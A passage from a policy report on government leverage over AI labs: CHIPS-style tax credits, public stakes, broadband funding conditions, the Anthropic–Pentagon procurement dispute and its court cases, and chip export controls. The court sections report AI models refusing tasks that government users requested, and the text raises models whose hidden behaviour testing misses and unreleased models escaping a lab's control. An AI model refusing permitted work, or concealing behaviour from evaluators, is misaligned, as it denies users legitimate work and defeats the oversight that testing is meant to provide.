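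Friar withdrew the suggestion the same night, explaining that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already ruled out a federal bailout. On 7 November, officials said they were not considering the idea (Bloomberg, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

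In a letter to the White House science office on 27 October, nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had proposed extending the CHIPS Act's tax credit for chip factories to more of the supply chain, including AI data centres. The company argued that this would "lower the effective cost of capital" and reduce the risk of early investment. It also pointed to federal lending programmes that could speed up the construction of power lines. Altman's denial covered guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres, so it did not withdraw the request for tax credits.

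That request could be worth far more than a guarantee. The credit for chip factories now covers 35% of qualifying investment. Foxconn's chairman put the cost of a data centre at $47 billion per gigawatt. If Congress applied the same rate to that whole cost, the owner would receive about $16 billion per gigawatt. Six idle months cost about $3.9 billion per gigawatt, so the credit would be worth about as much as opening two years earlier. Congress would probably apply it to only part of the cost, but even a credit on half the cost would be worth more than avoiding a year's delay.

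Congress could attach security terms to such a credit. Orrick noted that companies claiming the chip credit accept limits on expansion in China similar to those on grants. Every lab that claimed a data centre credit would face the same terms. But tax auditors lack the expertise to judge how well a lab protects its model weights. They would need certificates from a body that has it, and the law would have to define the standard clearly enough for a court to apply.

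### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

The two 2026 proposals for public ownership of AI companies, OpenAI's 5% fund and Senator Sanders's 50% bill, differ mainly in size. A 5% stake in OpenAI, on terms like those of the government's stake in Intel, would give the public a share of the company's profits but almost no say in how it trains or releases models. A 50% stake could give the government control, but only if the government could vote its shares.

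The administration may lack the authority to buy such stakes without Congress's approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* explains that Congress has let only a few bodies hold equity, including the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration. Officials have relied instead on laws such as the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act, which earlier administrations used for grants, loans and other support without ownership. The article, by a former assistant defence secretary, supports public stakes in defence suppliers but calls for Congress to set rules against favouritism and conflicts of interest.

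A lab could also lose business abroad if the federal government owned part of it. Intel, which earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned investors that foreign governments might impose new rules on it because the U.S. government was a large shareholder. A European bank or ministry might worry more about an AI model than about a processor, because the model may handle its confidential documents.

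### Public computers in Britain and Europe

Governments can also own the computers and decide who uses them. The British government paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, and gives researchers and smaller companies time on it. Its Sovereign AI Unit, set up in 2025 with up to £500 million, supports British AI companies. The European Union plans to raise €20 billion in public and private money for up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

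These programmes are small compared with the labs' own plans. The biggest American cloud companies spend £500 million in about eight hours. A gigafactory's chips would need roughly 140 to 200 megawatts, while OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts at Portsmouth. Public computing time therefore gives a government little influence over OpenAI or Google, but it could matter a lot to start-ups and universities that cannot afford their own machines.

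Safety duties in the EU and Britain come mainly from outside their public computing programmes. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they use a public computer. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models under voluntary arrangements with the labs. A gigafactory operator could still set further conditions, such as a security review before a large training run. It would know who was using the machine and could stop the run if the user broke the terms, which a utility supplying a private data centre could not easily do.

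### Broadband money and state AI laws

Governments can also use funding conditions against regulation. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order that put states with AI laws at risk of losing federal broadband money. Congress had provided $42.45 billion for the broadband programme in 2021, mainly to connect homes without fast internet. After the administration changed the rules in 2025, states' construction plans needed only about half of that, leaving roughly $21 billion for other purposes.

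The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify state AI laws it considered onerous and to issue a policy making states with such laws ineligible for the leftover money, as far as federal law allowed. It also directed other agencies to consider attaching conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had an AI law could qualify for those grants by agreeing not to enforce it while the funding lasted.

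Under this condition on broadband money, the state has to give something up, whereas under the CHIPS Act the company does. The state would lose either the money or its AI law, and if it gave up the law, AI companies would be free of a rule without promising anything in return. The pressure varies by state, because one with $500 million left over has far more to lose than one that needs nearly all its allocation for cables, even if their AI laws are identical. The money is also a one-time sum, so a state that has received and spent it has less reason to keep its AI laws weak.

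The administration has a similar tool for dealing with foreign governments. A July 2025 order set up a programme that uses federal loans, guarantees and investment to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. According to Chen, officials can make exports under the programme depend on whether the buyer's country has "pro‑innovation" regulation. A government that wanted American help to pay for a data centre might have to loosen its AI rules first.

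## Government contracts and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

When a government buys an AI model, it can write conditions into the contract and go to another supplier if the company refuses them. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used this power to demand fewer restrictions on how it could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department excluded the company as a threat to national security. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the exclusion was lawful.

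### How a buyer sets terms

Eligibility rules determine which companies can sell to a government. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defence officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, Claude gained approval for the most sensitive unclassified work under FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before military staff can use it.

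The contract then sets out what the buyer may do with the model. AI companies usually set limits through a usage policy that customers agree to follow. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this clause cannot forbid a use that the law allows.

President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" also requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these principles, it must charge the supplier for removing the model. Neither this order nor Hegseth's clause requires a supplier to test its model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

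A government can also exclude a supplier. Under the ordinary procedure, called debarment, officials give the company notice and a chance to respond. Once the company is debarred, other contractors generally cannot give it a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for standard commercial products. Congress has passed supply-chain laws that let the Defense Secretary act faster against companies that might sabotage military systems.

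Excluding Anthropic from military work also affects contractors, because the military buys much of its technology through them. A contractor that builds Claude into an intelligence system has to replace Claude or risk losing the work. The exclusion may not legally extend to other uses. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department told Judge Rita Lin that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing military software. But a contractor would then have to keep its military work separate from its other work, and may find it simpler to drop Claude. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping it in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

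### From "any lawful use" to exclusion

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human deciding each strike.

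In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began negotiating over Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

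Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

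Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, this would have applied even to non-military work, such as an aircraft manufacturer's use of Claude to answer customers' emails.

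Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's four-page case against the company, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within two days the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from military systems within 180 days, and extended the ban to defence contractors' military work.

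### Why there were two cases

Hegseth relied on two laws. The first, passed in 2010, covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic therefore sued in both Washington and San Francisco on 9 March.

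| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | U.S. District Court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation under the 2010 law, Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | The exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Key words in the law | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
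| First decision | 26 March: suspended all three measures | 8 April: left the exclusion in force |
| Main decision | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |

Because of this split, Anthropic could win in court in San Francisco and still be unable to sell to the Pentagon. After the April decision, MeriTalk reported that the label still blocked contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. But civilian agencies could use them again under Judge Lin's order.

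### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Judge Lin's March ruling was a preliminary injunction, which protects a party while its case continues. She called it "Orwellian" to label an American company a potential adversary for disagreeing with the government (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

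In August Judge Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures, and the government could still win by proving that it would have taken them anyway. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

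Government lawyers argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had kept similar restrictions for two years while the department praised Claude and granted the company security clearances. She found that discussion of a supply-chain risk appeared in the government's records only after the dispute became public.

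She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, which might have corrected a basic mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not dispute, that once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what military users type.

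In court the government shifted to a different concern, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of its model before delivering it. Judge Lin answered that the department tests each version and decides when to install it. Tests can miss hidden behaviour, so the concern has some basis, but it applies to every company that supplies such models. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'.

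Judge Lin ruled that the 2010 law was about covert sabotage and did not cover an open disagreement over contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, as the law requires. The government conceded that no statute authorised his ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic. But Lin rejected one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers.

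### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI models "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

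Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September decision in case No. 26-1049, and Rao joined him. They interpreted the 2018 law broadly. As CCIA explains, they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive. They focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Under this reading, an honest company can be a supply-chain risk if its restrictions stop the military from using a product as it wants.

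*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports two facts that the court's majority relied on. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's support for AI regulation. In the majority's view, Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

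Judge Lin had considered similar incidents and found little of substance in them. In one, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another, an unnamed Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

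The majority was more willing to accept the Pentagon's judgement about the risks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This could happen even if Anthropic weren't hostile, and a model whose constraints make it refuse an order could do as much harm in a battle as one that a saboteur has altered.

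Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the wording and history of the 2018 law that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation once it can enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable.

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, and the word "adversary" in the 2010 law supports a narrower reading. The wording does not explain why the courts also disagreed about free speech and fair notice, since both applied the same Constitution to largely the same events.

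On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also complained that an American company now had less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the D.C. Circuit had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

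The San Francisco case may continue too. The government appealed against the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that observers expected the government to appeal against the August ruling.

### How strong each side's case is

The Pentagon argues that a military cannot rely on a supplier whose limits might interfere with an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. No commander would want to wait for a company's answer during an attack. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government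 and decline its business, but objected to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over Anthropic's usage policy. Amodei himself wrote that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

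Anthropic objected to losing other business and being designated a national security risk because it had refused two uses of Claude and explained why in public. It did not claim that the Pentagon had to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and it had offered to leave. According to an early analysis in Lawfare, Claude raised real concerns about reliability, but the designation went beyond the law.

The Pentagon has a strong case for changing suppliers, and Judge Lin agreed that it could. It has almost no case for Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which its own lawyers did not defend. The question is harder when a contractor builds its system on Claude, because the Pentagon may then have to live with restrictions it never agreed to. But the Pentagon could tell contractors not to use restricted models in military systems, and it could do so without calling the models'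 developers a security threat.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Most of the financial pressure on Anthropic came from the threat to its business outside the Pentagon agreement. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, about 0.2% of its annualized revenue of $47 billion in May, so cancelling it would hardly have hurt the company. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value.

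Anthropic documented much smaller losses in court. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Reuters reported in September that the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but Anthropic's detailed evidence in the San Francisco case was mostly a forecast of what would happen if all the measures stood.

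Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had continued to grow. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the measures by then. The growth shows that the remaining exclusion did not cripple the company, but it doesn't establish how much Anthropic would have earned without the dispute, especially since demand for AI models was rising quickly.

Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. According to a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the protections in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, so the designation may have influenced companies that had no part in the dispute.

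The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model to find and fix security flaws in software. Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on it, and the White House budget office reportedly began preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos. According to news reports that Anthropic gave the court, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had started to deploy the model. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Claude only weeks earlier.

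Judge Lin thought the government's interest in Mythos was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The government could reasonably trust a model to look for software flaws but not to help in combat, though its lawyers submitted no evidence to explain the difference. Its interest in Mythos also gave Anthropic some bargaining power, because agencies that exclude a leading lab lose access to its best models.

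### How a contract can weaken safeguards

Governments can use their buying power to strengthen AI safeguards or to remove them, depending on what the officials in charge want. President Biden's lease terms of January 2025 would have strengthened safeguards, but a year later the Pentagon used contracts to remove a company's restrictions.

The pressure partly worked. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use before the department threatened to designate it, but it refused to drop two, and a rival won a contract. Other labs have good reason to accept "any lawful use" from the start, since a company that refuses may lose far more than one contract.

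A lab can drop a usage restriction without changing its model. Anthropic's two bans were purely contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems. But the D.C. Circuit majority was also worried about restrictions built into Claude, so a lab that wants military work now has a reason to train its models to refuse less. It could limit this to a separate military version, as Anthropic has done with its Claude Gov models, but a smaller company might not be able to afford one.

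The same reasoning could help a government that wants stronger safeguards. If a supplier's motives do not matter, officials could try to exclude a model because hackers can easily take control of it or it behaves unpredictably, even if its developer is honest. They would still have to show that the weakness fits the law's definition, and the next administration could reverse their decision as easily as Trump revoked Biden's lease terms.

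Congress could set steadier limits than a company can. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a law against using AI for mass surveillance of Americans would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. Anthropic's restriction would apply only to Claude, so the Pentagon could avoid it by buying from OpenAI.

### What procurement can do about frontier risk

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent checks of AI companies, argues that procurement helps but cannot address frontier risk on its own. Anthropic's experience supports both points. To qualify for government work, the company went through months of vetting and let outsiders test each new version of its model, which few other customers could demand.

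But a buyer mainly examines the product it buys. A lab could pass every federal test on its government model while using a more capable, unreleased model for its own research. If that unreleased model escaped the lab's control or a foreign spy stole it, officials would probably get no warning through the contract. Labs that do not want government business would not have to meet the contract's terms.

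A government could get more influence from its purchases by setting eligibility rules for the whole company. It might require an independent audit of how a lab protects and tests all its most capable models, including unreleased ones. Contractors would want their suppliers to pass the audit, so the rule could affect much more business than the government's own contracts. Labs would also know the standard in advance, which Anthropic did not when Hegseth gave it three days to accept his terms.

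## Export licences and access to AI chips

A lab that turns down government contracts still needs chips. Since 2025, US officials have used their control over chip exports to obtain security promises, investment and a share of the revenue. Extending that control to sales inside the United States would probably require a new law.

### Why chips are easier to control than other goods

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared this supply chain with the one for nuclear equipment. Each product the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. US rules also cover chips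 made abroad with US technology, so the US government can block a shipment from Taiwan that never enters the United States.

The largest buyers are easy to identify, because only a few companies can pay for hundreds of thousands of chips and find the electricity to run them. They also have to keep buying, which gives officials many chances to refuse a licence. A one-gigawatt site with 700,000 chips, for example, needs 175,000 new ones a year if it replaces them every four years. Small orders are much harder to follow, because a few dozen servers fit in a lorry and a reseller can hide who will end up with them.

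### From application to inspection

An exporter first works out whether its chip needs a licence. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and the strictest controls generally start at 4,800.

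The exporter then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, naming the chips, the buyer, the final user and the purpose. The bureau consults the Defense, State and Energy Departments, and senior officials settle any disagreement. It can approve the sale, approve it with conditions, return the application or refuse it. For some destinations there is a presumption of denial, which means the exporter has to show why its sale deserves an exception. In a case-by-case review, the bureau weighs the application without that presumption.

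In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips bound for China from the first approach to the second, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that production for China will not take factory capacity from other customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers. The exporter also needs safeguards against improper remote use, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

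After delivery, the bureau can demand reports or send officials to check whether the chips are where they should be. A company that breaks the terms risks criminal charges, a fine of up to twice the value of the sale and the loss of its right to export. The bureau can also put a foreign buyer on the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* warned that the conditions would be hard to enforce in China, where the bureau lacks staff and legal authority. A Chinese buyer could promise to screen its customers but not do it, and American officials might never find out.

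Records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the bureau approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The bureau did not necessarily refuse the rest. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark the chips as approved but not shipped.

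In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. He also pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. An exporter has little reason to offer stricter terms if it knows that the bureau's head wants its sale to go through.

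### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for AI chip sales worldwide. The rule let the United States and 18 close allies buy almost freely and continued to bar sales to China and other countries under arms embargoes. It limited how much computing power the remaining countries, roughly 120 including India and the Gulf states, could import. The basic cap for each country was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Buyers could get more by accepting conditions.

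| Buyer outside the United States and close allies | Approximate limit, in H100s | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Small buyer | 1,700 a year, outside the national cap | Little beyond a notification |
| All ordinary buyers in one country | 50,000 through 2027 | Get licences |
| Country that signed an agreement with Washington | 100,000 through 2027 | Bring its technology controls closer to American ones |
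| Approved local operator | 320,000 per country by the end of 2027 | Meet security standards |
| Approved operator from the United States or a close ally | 7% of its AI computing in any one country | Meet security standards and keep 75% in the United States and close allies |

The 7% limit would have constrained even the largest American companies. To run a one-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a company would have needed about 14 gigawatts of capacity worldwide.

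Approved operators would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule also put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, which would have affected the labs directly. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised some cloud providers to ask whether customers planned to export models trained on the providers' machines, because the providers could share the blame for a violation.

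The rule never took effect in practice because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Chip makers and partner governments had protested against the rule. The bureau promised a replacement but did not formally cancel the rule for another 18 months, which left exporters unsure what still applied.

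That uncertainty may have let chips reach Chinese companies. Quartz (2026) described concerns that Chinese AI companies had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that companies headquartered in China still needed licences, wherever the chips were going, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. The guidance came a year after the announcement, which companies could have read differently in the meantime.

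### What the Gulf states offered

President Trump replaced the caps with separate deals. The week his administration dropped the rule, he announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, to be built by the Emirati technology company G42. The UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it built at home, and to tighten its rules against passing the chips on. According to press reports, the planned supply was up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Diffusion Rule would have limited ordinary buyers in the country to a tenth of that number in total over about three years.

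The UAE still needed licences to get the chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or the equivalent, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 35,000 chips use 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the Abu Dhabi campus's power capacity. G42 and its partners would need about 70 approvals of that size to fill the campus. If American inspectors found chips missing, Washington could delay the next shipment without having to recover chips already delivered.

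Supporters of the deals argued that Gulf governments would otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. Critics feared that Chinese companies would gain access to the chips anyway, and that a large share of the world's AI computing would fall under foreign governments' jurisdiction. The strength of the supporters' argument depends mainly on how many advanced chips Huawei could have exported in 2025. Huawei was struggling to meet demand in China, so Gulf governments probably had no strong alternative to American chips and Washington could have asked for more in return.

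OpenAI planned to use part of the campus. The terms that officials made public covered investment and the diversion of chips, but did not require OpenAI to let anyone test the models it would run there.

### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

In August 2025 President Trump agreed to license sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, if the company paid the government 15% of the revenue. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Fortune (2025) reported that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details. In December Trump extended the arrangement to the more powerful H200 and raised the share to 25%.

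The government collects the 25% as an import duty, even though the chips are going to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January 2026 rule requires testing in the United States, and Covington notes that direct shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to pass through American customs, where they are subject to a 25% duty under a proclamation of 14 January. Virtually all chips that will stay in the country are exempt.

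The roundabout method is meant to avoid conflict with the Constitution's Export Clause, which reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." TechTarget notes that the government may still charge fees for permits and other costs of exporting. But a charge of a quarter of a shipment's value is unrelated to the cost of processing an application.

Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the duty is in substance an export tax. In *Thames & Mersey*, the Supreme Court struck down a tax on insurance policies for export shipments because the insurance was an integral part of exporting. Dong sees the required stop in the United States as an integral part of exporting too. The argument is weaker against the 15% share, because Nvidia could ship the H20 straight from Taiwan and the Export Clause may cover only goods that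 leave American soil.

Dong has a simpler argument under the Export Control Reform Act, which bars any fee for considering a licence application. Officials can answer that the money is due at customs and does not depend on the bureau's decision. But Trump openly described the money as payment for permission. He also based the duty on a power to restrict imports that threaten national security, then applied it almost entirely to chips bound for export.

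Nvidia has little reason to challenge the duty in court, because it earns far more from the sales than it pays in duty. Dong thinks Nvidia's Chinese customers would also rather pay than lose the chips. Dong's list of parties that could sue includes rival chip makers, cloud companies, American AI labs and states that lose tax revenue. A lab would have to consider that the government it was suing also decides on the lab's licences and contracts.

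A licensing office is also supposed to refuse sales that are too dangerous, and a payment to the Treasury does not reduce the danger. If buyers had paid $25,000 for each of the 879,000 approved chips, the duty would have raised about $5.5 billion, which officials would have had to give up to refuse the sales. Accepting the payments would also make it harder for officials to persuade the Dutch government that ASML must give up its Chinese customers for security.

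Governments can deliberately use export controls for economic aims, and Kessler's case for keeping Chinese companies on American technology does not depend on the duty. CSIS's *Export Controls* objects to using the controls as a broad tool of industrial policy that directs private companies' decisions. It also doubts that H200 sales reduce the supply of newer Vera Rubin chips to American buyers, because the two chips have separate supply chains. Dong thought that delays to American buyers caused by such sales could be grounds for a lawsuit.

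### How Beijing moved companies to Chinese chips

China has so far limited the H200 trade more than American licences have. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them and announced no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A 25% duty on that amount would be about $600 million. Beijing had restricted imports, and around 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. China issues its own import licences case by case, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each Chinese company must keep most of the chips it may buy under its American licence outside the mainland.

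Chinese officials have also used electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, provinces with many data centres, were cutting power bills by up to half for sites that ran on Chinese chips. Sites with Nvidia chips did not qualify. Large technology companies had complained that domestic chips used 30–50% more electricity for the same work. With a 50% discount, a site that needs 40% more power pays

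1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7

times as much as it would with Nvidia's chips at the full price, a saving of 30%.

This is a more direct use of energy to steer AI companies than anything the American or British governments have tried. Officials can check compliance by inspecting the servers and stop the discount if an operator switches back. But electricity is a small share of a data centre's costs, so the subsidy mostly removes one objection to Chinese chips. It cannot make the chips faster or increase their supply. The import restrictions probably did more to change what companies bought.

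Together these measures weaken American leverage. The Tax Policy Center predicted in 2025 that a charge on Nvidia's sales would push China to make more of its own chips, and a year later James found that Chinese manufacturers were taking over the market. Washington can ask for little in return for a chip that Beijing does not want its companies to buy. But Chinese companies still want Nvidia's best chips for training, and many have rented them abroad.

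### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company can use AI chips without importing them. It can rent computing power at a data centre in Malaysia, send its data there, train a model and download the result. Dong's example is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which has trained models on cloud services from the American company Oracle. Until November 2026, such rentals did not generally need a licence.

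The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips when the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s, which draw roughly a megawatt.

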